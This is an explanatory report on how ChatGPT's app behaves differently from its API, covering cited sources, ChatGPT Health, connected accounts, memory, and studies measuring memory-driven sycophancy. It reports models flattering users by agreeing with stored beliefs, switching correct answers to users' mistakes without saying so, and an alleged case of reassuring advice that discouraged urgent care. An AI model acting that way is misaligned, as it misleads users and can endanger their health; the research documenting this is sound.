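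These results give little support to the idea that ChatGPT users get different medical advice from what researchers test, but they don't rule out occasional serious differences. The team recorded what answers mentioned, not whether the advice was right, and an answer can mention the emergency department to say that a visit is unnecessary. A dangerous mistake that occurs once in 500 answers would also probably not appear among the 150 answers from each main condition.

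### How much the cited pages overlap

The largest difference in substance was in the web pages that GPT-5.4 cited. Pu and colleagues used Jaccard overlap, the number of pages that two answers share divided by the number of different pages they cite between them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two answers about coffee and headaches each cite four pages and share one, they cite seven different pages in total, so the overlap is 1/7, or 14%.

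The pages cited in repeated answers to the same question overlapped by an average of 17% to 18% within the same access mode, and by 10.9% between the app and the API. With between four and five citations in each answer, two app answers shared roughly 1.3 pages, while an app answer and an API answer shared roughly 0.9. Much of the disagreement therefore occurs even when the access mode stays the same, and changing the mode adds to it. Overlap was higher when measured by website instead of page, at about 39% within a mode and 29.8% across modes.

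The Duke figure is more informative than some smaller ones because it has a baseline from repeated runs. Encarnación and colleagues found that the app and the API shared only 4% of their cited pages, but that figure mixes the effect of using the app rather than the API with ordinary variation between runs. In one of their examples, both gave the same correct answer to a question about hurtful language, but the app cited HelpGuide and Psychology Today, while the API cited Netsweeper.

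Jiang and colleagues tried to reconstruct the ChatGPT app's sources using the API and Google. They ran each question 20 times through the API with search on and added up to five pages of Google results. The combined results included 28.3% of the pages that GPT-5.3 cited in the app and 26.2% of those that GPT-5.5 cited. Another 20 runs in the app would also have missed some pages, since over 40% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved appeared in only one run out of 20. The API and Google results included a larger share of the websites, about half. A researcher can use the API to get a rough idea of which sites ChatGPT relies on, but not to learn which pages a user saw.

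### News sources and licensing deals

The Duke team cites an earlier study, *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, in which Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues (2025) found a difference between the sources that ChatGPT and the API gave for news questions. They also looked for signs that publishers with OpenAI licences received special treatment. The Decoder reported that the study covered more than 24,000 answers from German-speaking countries over five weeks.

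| Share of references | App (web version) | API |
|---|---|---|
| welt.de and bild.de, owned by Axel Springer | about 13% | 2% |
| Public broadcasters | 34.6% | 12.2% |

Welt.de was the most cited source in the app but ranked 61st in the API. Encyclopedic sources such as Wikipedia made up almost 15% of the API's citations. Welt's publisher, Axel Springer, signed a deal with OpenAI in December 2023, according to Axios' *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* (2023).

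The licence might explain why the app cited these outlets so often, but the app may simply favour well-known outlets. It also favoured public broadcasters, and its sources matched the most popular German media better than the API's did. Comparing Axel Springer's sites with equally popular unlicensed ones would better test the licence's effect. Either way, a researcher who used only the API would have almost completely missed how prominent Axel Springer's outlets were in the app.

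### ChatGPT Health

ChatGPT Health combines several ways an app can differ from its API model. OpenAI announced it in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) on 7 January as a separate area of the app. Users could connect medical records and wellness apps, but they had to give explicit permission for each app, even one they had already connected to ordinary chats.

In July, OpenAI made ChatGPT Health available to adults in the United States on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans and extended it to everyday conversations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026). OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week asked ChatGPT health questions. Pu and colleagues describe three main components: models with dedicated health training, automatic activation when ChatGPT detects a personal health question,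 and optional medical records and wellness data.

The training and activation made little difference in the Duke tests. On the 42 questions where Health activated, its answers were slightly easier to read than standard ChatGPT's and asked for more information 11 percentage points more often. The medical items in the two sets of answers overlapped almost as much as those in repeated answers from the same mode. OpenAI may use the same health training for both, which would explain the similarity. The team collected the two sets more than three months apart, so even the small differences may not be due to Health.

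Health did not activate on the other eight questions, all of which concerned another person's health, even though the researchers had selected it manually. This fits OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, which describes the connected feature as being for the user's own records. It is also sensible, since a mother who asks about her son's fever would not want an answer based on her own prescriptions. But parents and carers who choose Health may not realize that they are getting ordinary ChatGPT.

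Connected records could change answers far more than the Duke tests suggest. If the subscriber with headaches and blood-pressure tablets connected her records, ChatGPT could use a current list of her medicines instead of whatever she had mentioned in old chats. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* quoted a speaker at OpenAI's briefing as saying the company was now evaluating answers that use connected data. Independent researchers would need realistic records and accounts to do the same.

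On 14 September, OpenAI applied its general plugin setting to new Health connections (plugins are add-ons that link ChatGPT to other services). By default, ChatGPT can now use health data from these connections when relevant without asking each time, but it still asks before sensitive actions such as emailing the data to someone. OpenAI reported that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use their data this way.

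### Which connected accounts can inform an answer

Between May and October 2026, OpenAI's release notes recorded several new connections.

| Connection | What ChatGPT can use or do | Plans in the release notes |
|---|---|---|
| Finances | Spending, bills, debts and investments | Pro in May, Plus in June, Free and Go in October (US) |
| Gmail or Outlook | Draft and send email from a chat | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise (June, web) |
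| Health | Medical records and Apple Health data | Free, Go, Plus and Pro (July, US adults) |
| Google Drive | Files and folders in ChatGPT's Library | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and some institutional plans (August) |
| Several Google accounts | Email, calendars and contacts from more than one account | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise (August) |
| iCloud | Email and calendar | All plans (October) |

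With these connections, ChatGPT can use the user's bank balance and calendar to answer a question such as "Can I afford to take Friday off?" Without them, the same model can only give general advice or ask for the figures. A developer building similar connections through the API would have to guess how ChatGPT chooses which emails to read and how much of each to pass to the model.

Two people who have connected the same apps may still get different answers. Since June, users have been able to choose whether ChatGPT asks every time before it uses a connected app, before it makes changes, or only before it makes important changes. If someone declines a request to read their inbox, ChatGPT will answer without reading it.

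Temporary chats exclude connections by default. When OpenAI revised them in August, it let users choose to personalize a temporary chat with plugins, memory and custom instructions. Researchers often use temporary chats to avoid carrying information from one test to the next, as the Duke team did for its standard ChatGPT tests. Tests run this way leave out the connections that many users rely on.

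### What happens when a tool disappears

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI removed canvas, an editor for working on documents and code beside the chat, from GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking. ChatGPT instead placed writing and code in blocks inside its replies. Paying users could keep using canvas for a limited time by selecting an older model.

It would be hard to isolate the effect of removing canvas from ChatGPT by comparing drafts from before and after that date, because the same update also changed the model's style. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant write more naturally, with fewer very long or bullet-heavy answers. The new style also reached the API, which had never included canvas.

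Users can remove tools themselves. Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI opened to all logged-in users in June, protects against attacks that try to steal data through the web. It also restricts live browsing and deep research, so someone who turns it on may get an older answer to a question about the news. Some tools work only in certain parts of ChatGPT. The restaurant booking search that OpenAI added in August works in ordinary chats but not in ChatGPT Work.

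### When a tool difference matters to a specification

Many of these differences affect only presentation. A rule requiring honest or accurate answers applies equally to a paragraph, a bulleted list and a reply with emoji. Moving a draft from canvas to a writing block doesn't normally change whether it follows the rules. Reading level is a borderline case, because a patient who can't understand correct advice may not benefit from it.

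Search affects compliance more directly, since it can change whether an answer is true and whether its sources are reliable. The Decoder reported that when researchers in the German news study asked ChatGPT for a wider range of sources, it sometimes cited propaganda outlets or nonexistent websites. Testing a rule about reliable sourcing only through the API would involve a noticeably different set of websites from those the app cites.

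Connected accounts raise privacy questions that a plain API test cannot cover. A model might follow every privacy rule in such a test and still copy a colleague's medical news from the user's inbox into an email to someone else. Other privacy risks don't depend on the model's behaviour. OpenAI does not use connected health records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its foundation models or target ads. But Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) pointed out that litigants or government agencies could obtain health information through a subpoena or court order.

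Small differences in chatbot behaviour could do the most harm when a user needs urgent advice. Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored health answers to a user's religious identity and failed to recommend immediate care during a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. The lawsuit concerns personalization, which their tests excluded, but even in those tests GPT-5.4 asked for further information less often in the app than through the API. For most questions this affects only the style of the conversation, but if a user has a headache that might have started suddenly and severely, a follow-up question could reveal that they need emergency care.

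## What real users' accounts show about memory and personalization

Users choose which mailbox or bank to connect to ChatGPT, but the software selects most of the details it saves to memory from their chats. New test accounts have no chat history, so the best evidence about memory comes from people who donate their account data or paste test questions into their own accounts.

### How a remembered fact reaches an answer

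OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory twice since it introduced the feature in April 2024. In the first version, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT wrote separate notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which condenses information from many past chats. The third version, released in June 2026, keeps a broad summary up to date instead of relying on a list of notes, although some users can return to the list in their settings.

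The table shows the main routes by which facts about the subscriber with headaches could reach the model. The examples are invented.

| Route | Who or what selects the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | The user, in the settings | "Keep answers short" |
| Saved memory, on request | The user, during a chat | She works night shifts |
| Saved memory, automatic | ChatGPT, during a chat | She takes blood-pressure tablets |
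| Past chats | ChatGPT, when they seem relevant | A conversation in March about poor sleep |
| Condensed summary | The background process | She works nights and is trying to sleep better |

Custom instructions can also set a manner. In 2025, the form asked users what traits ChatGPT should have.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the software looks for earlier context when it is likely to improve a response, then gives the model the selected material along with the user's question. When a subscriber asks about her headaches, ChatGPT may therefore not search her history. Two questions can also bring up different parts of the same history, so an account with memory switched on is not one fixed test condition.

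ChatGPT may also use a detail stored in memory, such as a user's location or diet, to write a better web search query, which can change the pages the model receives.

Gemini and Claude also have memory features, but most of the research on stored memories concerns ChatGPT. Wang, Ho and Koyejo noted in 2025 that Gemini used people's search history, so its answers could reflect something the user had never typed into a chatbot.

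### What users can see and change

On 5 May 2026, OpenAI introduced memory sources on all of ChatGPT's consumer plans, according to Devicebase's *Memory sources and more personalized responses in ChatGPT* (2026), which reproduces OpenAI's note. A button under a personalized answer opens a list of material that contributed to it, such as a past chat, a saved memory or a file. A subscriber who found an entry about her blood-pressure tablets there, for example, could correct or delete it.

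According to VentureBeat, OpenAI warned at launch that the list of sources "may not show every factor that shaped an answer". The separate memory summary is only an overview, so a fact missing from both might still have influenced a reply. Shared links omit the sources, so when someone posts a strange answer through one, readers cannot check whether memory contributed to it.

Users have several ways to limit memory, but most leave something behind.

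| Control | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Turn memory off | Stops personalization from memory | Past chats, which can produce new memories if the user turns it on again |
| "Don't mention this again" | Reduces references to a fact | The original source |
| Delete a chat | Removes the conversation | Any separate saved memory made from it |
| Delete a saved memory | Stops ChatGPT from using that entry | Mentions in past chats, and possibly logs for up to 30 days |
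| Unpersonalized temporary chat | Neither uses nor creates memories | Nothing in memory, unless the user saves the chat |

To remove a fact from ChatGPT completely, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where it first came up and every copy in files or connected apps. Even with memory off, ChatGPT may use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. This exception probably covers the safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in 2026, so a test on an old account with memory off may still reflect some of the account's history.

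OpenAI's help article doesn't specify whether the newer memory system is on by default for consumer accounts. It is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in Enterprise workspaces with regulated data, where administrators decide who may use it.

### What 65 accounts contained

European data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, ACM Web Conference 2026) analysed copies that 80 ChatGPT users had obtained and donated. The participants came from the survey platform Prolific, and each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Most lived in Europe or the United States, and 58 were men.

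The researchers searched the data for the message that ChatGPT's memory tool leaves after an update, then matched each update to the user's preceding message. They found 2,050 memory entries in 65 of the accounts. Users seemed to have asked for only 84 of these entries (4%), and ChatGPT created the rest without a detected request.

That 96% depends on a keyword search for terms such as "remember", "save", "store" and "forget". The search could miss a request phrased differently, such as "from now on, call me Al", and could wrongly count a question about how to save money as a request. The terms listed in the paper are all English, although 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. If the researchers did not translate the terms, the true share of automatic memories is somewhat lower. But that share would fall below half only if the search had missed more than 900 requests. *Vulnerabilities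 in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share, 95.36%, among 7,051 memory updates.

The two papers disagree about whether this contradicts OpenAI's documentation. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* contrasts the result with OpenAI's assurance that "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". Dash and colleagues consider the practice consistent with OpenAI's policy, because the same documentation stated that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked. OpenAI had disclosed automatic saving, but a user who read only the assurance would misunderstand how memory usually works. This disagreement matters less for the 2026 system, which is designed to update memories automatically.

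Dash and colleagues then used GPT-4o to label what the entries contained.

| Content | Share of entries | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data of any kind, as the GDPR defines it | 28% | 91% |
| Special-category data, such as health or religion | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological information, such as wishes or emotions | 52% | 97% |

The 28% of memories includes ordinary personal data such as names, although the paper calls all of it sensitive in one place. The 7% is closer to what most people would call sensitive. Health was the most common subject in that 7%, and 35% of participants had health information in memory.

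OpenAI's documentation stated that ChatGPT would not remember sensitive information unless the user asked. Seven per cent of the 2,050 entries is about 144, so even if all 84 detected requests had concerned sensitive facts, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 sensitive entries without being asked. However, GPT-4o's labels for the two legal categories matched human checkers' labels only 74% of the time on average, so a share as small as 7% is very uncertain.

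The psychological labels were more reliable, with 93% agreement. Nearly three-quarters of these entries recorded a desire, defined broadly to include preferences and goals. Only 14% recorded an emotion. One example in the paper combines a user's name with a fear of failure in career decisions. Many people would consider such a note private, but a list of legally sensitive categories could easily leave it out.

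The paper's claim that 84% of memories are directly grounded in users' own words is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers measured how many of a memory's words appeared anywhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. Common words will often match by chance in a long history. When they checked only the message that triggered the memory, the figure fell to 47%.

They also asked GPT-4o whether each memory followed from the history. It classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing something the user had written, 14% as logical inferences, and the other 9% as having weak support or none, although some of these may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana."

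The 65 participants had about 32 entries each, so 9% would be roughly three doubtful memories per person. A wrong guess about music does little harm. But if the subscriber with headaches had once asked about her mother's tablets and ChatGPT had recorded them as her own, the mistake could affect the medical advice it gives her months later.

### The same questions in 800 accounts

Stored memories show what ChatGPT could use, but not how much they change its answers. Wang, Ho and Koyejo came closer to measuring this in their comparison of answers from people's accounts and from the API, where only 35% of the account answers named Tesla, a far smaller share than through the API. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, in equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The ChatGPT users selected GPT-4o mini and the Gemini users selected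 Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same models the researchers called through the API.

Each participant started a new chat for each of 13 questions. Nine of the questions asked for recommendations on topics such as films, credit cards or university subjects. Two were medical questions from the MMLU benchmark, and two asked whether an everyday action was ethically acceptable.

The accounts gave more varied answers than the API on all nine recommendation questions, by each of the three measures the researchers used. When the question was "What are some companies I might like?", for example, the clothing company Patagonia appeared in 91% of API answers but 37% of account answers. Greater variety may well be an improvement here, because a model that names Tesla to almost everyone is not adapting its suggestions to the person.

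Varying answers are harder to defend when a question has one right answer. On one medical question, the answers across accounts included all four options. The researchers had chosen benchmark questions on which even the API gave varying answers, so this result does not show how often personalization causes factual mistakes.

Wang, Ho and Koyejo repeated the questions through the API at a temperature of 1 to see how much the API model's answers vary by chance. Answers from the participants' accounts varied more. But the survey had each participant ask the chatbot each question only once, so the researchers could not measure how much answers vary within one account.

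Two hypothetical explanations for the Tesla result show why this matters. In the first, the app's system prompt lowers every user's chance of getting a Tesla recommendation to 35%, and memory has no effect. In the second, memory makes ChatGPT always recommend Tesla to 35% of users and never to the rest.

| Explanation | Accounts that name Tesla at the first attempt | Of those, accounts that name it again |
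|---|---|---|
| Same chance for everyone | 35% | 35% |
| Fixed difference between users | 35% | 100% |

One answer per account would give 35% under both explanations, so a second answer from each account is needed to distinguish them. The real explanation could be a mixture of the two, and participants' locations, searches and subscription plans could add further differences.

The survey may also have increased personalization. It asked ChatGPT participants to make sure memory was on and invited them to fill in custom instructions if they wanted to use them in daily life. People who leave both features alone might get answers closer to the API's. Half of those who started the survey did not finish, some because they were reluctant to log in to a chatbot account. The final group may therefore have been unusually comfortable with chatbots.

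Participants were supposed to start a new chat for each question, but some did not. The researchers checked 50 of the conversation links that participants shared, of which 32 worked and led to the right question. Four of those 32 contained earlier conversation. Some variation in the answers may therefore have come from what the participant had asked earlier in the same chat.

These weaknesses come with using real accounts, which contain histories that a researcher would struggle to invent. Wang, Ho and Koyejo also added made-up profiles and other people's chats to API requests, which gives more control over what the model receives. In ChatGPT, a researcher could now get some of both advantages by having each participant ask the same question in personalized and unpersonalized temporary chats. The account and plan would stay the same, but the comparison would measure the combined effect of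 memory, plugins and custom instructions.

### Benefits, and personalization that users did not want

OpenAI illustrates the benefits of memory with an underwater photographer who asked what to buy for automatic flash. Without memory, ChatGPT gave a long checklist and left the user to check compatibility. With memory, it recommended a trigger for the photographer's camera and warned that probably no single trigger would work fully with both of their flash models.

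Another of OpenAI's examples shows how memory can narrow an answer. A traveller asks how to spend a few free days in Singapore. The generic reply recommends the city's food halls, while the personalized one gives them low priority because the user dislikes cramped seating when eating alone. This helps if the dislike is general, but a user who had only complained about one bad lunch would miss a good suggestion without knowing why.

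Outdated memories can also lead ChatGPT to give the wrong answer. OpenAI describes a user who has returned home to California, asks for takeaway food and gets suggestions for restaurants in Singapore. The company reports that its 2026 system did better in tests of recalling facts, following preferences and noticing that time has passed. The tests measured whether ChatGPT uses stored information correctly, not whether users prefer the resulting answers.

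Users give practical reasons for wanting personalization. In *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), a qualitative study of people who customize social AI, 83% of participants wanted more useful or efficient support. Several wanted the AI to remember important preferences so they would not have to start from scratch each time. The study does not show whether customization improved the AI's answers, and people who see no benefit in it would be unlikely to take part.

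What users want can also be hard to predict. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) describes interviews with about 20 people about research reports that software had tailored to them. Four language models were then asked to predict which parts of the personalization each person had liked. The test included two liked items for every disliked one, so always answering "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the four models did significantly better than that.

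This is a small test of a specialized product, but it is a reason not to rely on language models alone to judge whether memory helps. A model that can check whether a meal plan is vegetarian may still be unable to tell whether the user wanted ChatGPT to bring up their diet.

### A lawsuit over reassuring medical advice

A lawsuit over a pulmonary embolism shows how hard it is to trace bad advice to a chatbot's memory. In July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. According to Quartz (2026), his complaint alleges that he spent months asking ChatGPT about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. The chatbot, then running GPT-4o, allegedly told him to stay at home and rest in a recliner, and said he would need professional care only after eight to ten more episodes. He later had an embolism that nearly killed him.

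The press reported these allegations within days of the filing, before any court could have tested them. The suit accuses OpenAI of negligence and the unauthorized practice of medicine. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice in first case* summarizes the company's reply as a statement that ChatGPT is not a doctor.

Engadget's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT health advice that almost killed a pastor* quotes an alleged reply to Winters that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail." MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* reports that, according to the filings, ChatGPT drew on his earlier questions about religion to assure him that he would recover. Memory could explain this, but so could a single long conversation in which he had mentioned his faith.

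Winters's account data might help settle the question. The records that Dash and colleagues analysed show when ChatGPT saved a memory and what the user had written just before. If a saved memory mentioned Winters's religion, his lawyers could probably find it. His records might show less if ChatGPT had drawn on past chats through the background process introduced in 2025.

Even a saved note about Winters's faith would not prove that the note caused the medical advice. GPT-4o might have told anyone with those symptoms to rest, and memory might have changed only the wording. According to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT first told him to see a physician but dropped that advice in later conversations. ChatGPT also allegedly encouraged him to ignore friends and family who urged him to get care.

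Accumulated memory could have caused that change, but so could OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o or the length of the conversations. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o's referrals to help declined after the first few turns, even in new accounts. To separate these explanations, an expert would need to send Winters's messages to the same version of GPT-4o with and without his stored context. Outsiders can no longer do this in ChatGPT because OpenAI removed the model from the app five months before he sued.

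## Controlled experiments on how stored profiles change answers

Nobody outside OpenAI can replay Winters's ChatGPT conversations with and without his stored context, but researchers can run similar comparisons on current models through the API. They keep the model and question fixed, change the stored information, and compare the answers. In most of these experiments, a saved belief or preference made models agree with users more or answer less accurately, though the size of the effect depended heavily on the model and how the software stored and presented the information.

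### A restaurant question with different memories

In a hypothetical experiment, a user asks, "Is the Harbour Grill a good choice for dinner tonight?" The restaurant is expensive, and the prompt includes its poor hygiene report. The researcher asks the question 100 times with each version of the user's memory.

| Stored information | Answers that warn about nuts | Answers that mention the hygiene report |
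|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 90 |
| The user plays the cello | 5 | 90 |
| The user has a nut allergy | 85 | 90 |
| The user believes expensive restaurants are always hygienic | 5 | 60 |

The cello is a control, which checks that adding any text at all doesn't change the answers. The allergy produces 80 more warnings about nuts, as it should. The belief about expensive restaurants removes 30 warnings about hygiene, although it has no effect on the state of the kitchen. In the notation of the first section, the effect of a stored item *s* on a behaviour *B* is

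$$\Delta = P(B \mid m, x, c_u + s) - P(B \mid m, x, c_u)$$

with the tools also held fixed. The formula measures how much memory matters but can't determine whether the change is good. For that, the researcher needs a rule for separating useful adaptation from sycophancy.

A workable rule is that facts about the user may change what the model recommends, but the user's beliefs should not change what it says is true. Tastes count as facts about the user, so someone who likes quiet restaurants should get different suggestions from someone who likes crowded ones. A belief can still affect what the model explains. If a user thinks expensive restaurants are cleaner, the model might point out that high prices don't guarantee a clean kitchen.

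Personal advice is harder to judge. A stored note that a friend has broken six promises to the user might reasonably change the model's answer about who is at fault in their latest quarrel. A note that the user is sensitive to criticism might justify gentler wording, but not a different verdict.

### Two weeks of conversations from 38 students

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), researchers at MIT and Penn State, used context from real people in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 38 students at American colleges to use the study's chatbot instead of their usual one for two weeks. The chatbot ran GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each student's messages in one continuous conversation. Each student sent an average of 90 queries, on subjects from household budgets to quantum computing.

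The team then gave five models ten short personal conflicts adapted from the forum "Am I the Asshole", where users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all ten. The Stanford test in which apps were more reassuring than APIs with memory off also drew on this forum. Each model answered without context, with a student's conversations, and with a profile of up to 20 sentences that a language model had condensed from those conversations. As a control, it also answered after unrelated synthetic conversations of similar length. An answer counted as sycophantic if GPT-4o judged that it did not suggest the user had done anything wrong.

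The table gives the rate without context and the change in percentage points with each kind of context. Changes marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Model | No context | Synthetic conversations | Student's conversations | Student's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6 (n.s.) | +2.1 (n.s.) | +32.7 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |
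| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | −6.3 (n.s.) |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | +4.9 (n.s.) | +2.8 (n.s.) |

The largest changes in the paper's summary, "+45%" for Gemini and 33% for Claude, are in percentage points, so Gemini's rate rose from 30% to roughly 75%. The 45-point figure applies only to participants who were neither men nor liberals, because the regression estimates separate adjustments for those groups. The average across all participants, weighted by group size, is about 42 points.

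The profiles had little bearing on who was at fault in the ten conflicts, so such a large change is unlikely to be useful adaptation. But the profile may not have caused all of the change. The prompt that supplied it also told the model to respond according to the user's personality, and the prompts with raw conversations did not. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may have mattered more than the information in the profile. Testing the instruction with an empty profile would help separate their effects.

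Some of the verdicts are also debatable. The team shortened the forum posts and removed many details, and one scenario now ends with a user asking whether it is wrong to want quiet time after work, to which many sensible people would answer no. This makes the rates without context hard to interpret, but a change caused by a stranger's profile is still a concern.

The synthetic conversations contained nothing about the user, yet they raised agreement in three of the models. With GPT 4.1 Mini, they had about the same effect as the student's own conversations. Some apparent personalization may therefore come from having a long stretch of text before the question. Llama's results are less reliable because the researchers excluded 55% of the synthetic conversations and 38% of the real ones, which made the model produce nonsense.

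### Mirroring of political views

Jain and colleagues also tested whether models matched students' politics. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each to explain one policy that the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration or taxes. Students saw one explanation written with their own conversations as context and one without, in random order, and rated how closely each reflected their views on a four-point scale.

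Adding the conversations did not significantly change the average rating for either model. The effect depended on whether the model could infer the student's politics. The team asked each model to describe the student's political views. Students judged Claude's description at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases and GPT 4.1 Mini's in 71%. When the description was very accurate, ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.25 points higher for GPT 4.1 Mini than when the model inferred nothing.

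The differences are modest, and the researchers did not assign accuracy at random. Students whose politics were easy to infer may have differed in other ways, and a generous rater might score both the description and the explanation highly. However, the change between a student's two ratings also tended to be more positive when the description was accurate, which general generosity would not explain.

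The political test used only the conversations, so it does not show whether a condensed profile would cause more mirroring. Mirroring is also harder to classify than agreement. When someone asks for one possible policy rather than a neutral survey, suggesting a policy they might support is not a factual error. But if ChatGPT did this with every political question, a user would rarely see a proposal from the other side.

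### Misleading preferences in financial questions

In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on questions about company accounts, which have known answers and so avoid disputes about who was at fault. The researchers work for Writer, which sells AI products and so has a commercial interest in the subject. For each question, they invented beliefs, preferences or past behaviour that pointed towards a wrong answer, and supplied this information either directly in the prompt or as the result of a memory tool.

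The table shows the share of correct answers on FinanceBench, one of their two sets of questions.

| What the model received | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 87% | 89% | 83% |
| Neutral added context | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| A user who proposes a wrong answer | 87% | 69% | 71% |
| Misleading preferences in the prompt | 49% | 55% | 24% |
| Misleading preferences from a memory tool | 79% | 73% | 39% |

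Neutral context had little effect, so the additional text alone can't explain the drop. Misleading preferences lowered scores more than a user openly proposing a wrong answer did. A model that passes the usual sycophancy test, in which the user disputes its answer, may therefore still be misled by a preference in its memory. GPT-5.2 is the clearest example, since open disagreement did not lower its score.

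The effect also depended on how the preferences reached the model. GPT-5.2 lost 38 points when they were in the prompt but only 8 when they came from a memory tool. The opposite was true of Claude Opus 4.5 on the second set of questions, where it kept its accuracy with preferences in the prompt but lost 11 points when they came from the tool.

Following a user's preferences is sometimes legitimate in finance. For example, if an analyst always excludes one-off costs from profit, an assistant that does the same and says so is being useful. Zhao and colleagues therefore recorded whether each answer acknowledged the influence of the user's information. With preferences in the prompt, GPT-5.2 acknowledged it in 26% of its FinanceBench answers. About three-quarters of its wrong answers did not acknowledge it, so a user would not have known from them that the figure reflected their own assumptions.

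The researchers wrote the misleading preferences to fit each question, and such a match would rarely occur by chance in a real account. Their results therefore show how much a harmful memory can change an answer, but not how common such memories are in real accounts.

### When a memory keeps the mistake and loses the correction

A second paper from Writer, *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), examined how such a memory might form. The researchers generated conversations in which a simulated user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or morality. They then asked a related question by itself, after the whole conversation, or with memories that a commercial system had extracted from the conversation. The systems were Mem0, MemOS and Zep, which developers can add to their own chatbots.

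The main measure is how often the model switched to the user's mistaken answer, counting only questions it answered correctly without context. GPT-5.2's results varied by subject.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Switched on moral questions | Correct on moral questions | Switched on science and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.0% | 94.8% | 1.3% |
| The whole earlier conversation | 5.7% | 89.7% | 1.1% |
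| Memories from Mem0 | 41.2% | 55.7% | 3.5% |
| Memories from MemOS | 34.3% | 62.3% | 2.6% |
| Memories from Zep | 18.1% | 78.6% | 3.7% |

Mem0 reduced the model's accuracy on the moral questions almost to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The source of these questions had excluded controversial norms, so the user was defending conduct that most people would call wrong. The user's values therefore seem a weak reason for the model to change its answers.

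The paper's most striking figure, a 25-fold increase in sycophancy, comes from one model with one memory system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in 1.6% of cases when it had the whole earlier conversation and in 40.2% with Mem0. The increase of almost 39 percentage points is serious, but the ratio is so high because the starting rate was close to zero. The same comparison for GPT-5.2 on moral questions gives about a sevenfold increase.

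A short memory misled models more than the full conversation from which it came. Bensal and colleagues attribute this mainly to extraction. For example, if a user claims that antibiotics cure colds and the assistant explains that they don't work on viruses, a memory system might save only "User believes antibiotics cure colds", so the model later receives the mistake without the correction.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing how the assistant had replied in the earlier conversation. When the assistant criticized the user's moral view instead of supporting it, switching fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. Mem0 seems to have kept little of what the assistant said. When the user accepted the criticism, the switching rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%. Stored memories may therefore be misleading when people change their minds but don't say so.

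Memories of a correct user opinion corrected between 72% and 87% of the model's initial mistakes on moral questions, and around 40% on science and medicine. Memories moved the model towards the user's opinion whether or not that opinion was correct.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026), another test of sycophancy in memory systems, supports the finding about accuracy. In four comparisons, models scored about 11 to 13 points lower on questions of objective fact with Mem0 than with no memory.

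### PersistBench and the two ways to misuse a memory

A chatbot could pass all these tests by ignoring everything it knew about the user, including the nut allergy. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026, ICML) therefore tests both harmful and useful memories. Each of its 500 cases has a question and between 4 and 16 invented memories.

Two hundred cases test whether a memory from an unrelated part of the user's life wrongly affects the answer. In one, the user asks for deep-sea documentaries, and the memory records a fear of deep water after a diving accident. Some models warned the user about the phobia instead of recommending films. Another 200 cases test whether a stored belief or identity makes the model endorse something it should assess objectively. The last 100 require the model to use relevant memories, and partial use counts as a failure.

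Across 18 models, the median failure rates were 53% for leakage, about 97% for sycophancy and 16.5% for useful memories. The first two are high partly because a case counted as failed if any of three answers was bad. Counting one answer per case gives medians of about 28% for leakage and 87% for sycophancy, which are closer to what one user would see on these questions.

| Failures with one answer per case | Leakage | Sycophancy | Useful memories missed or only partly used |
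|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 36.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 76.0% | 2.0% |
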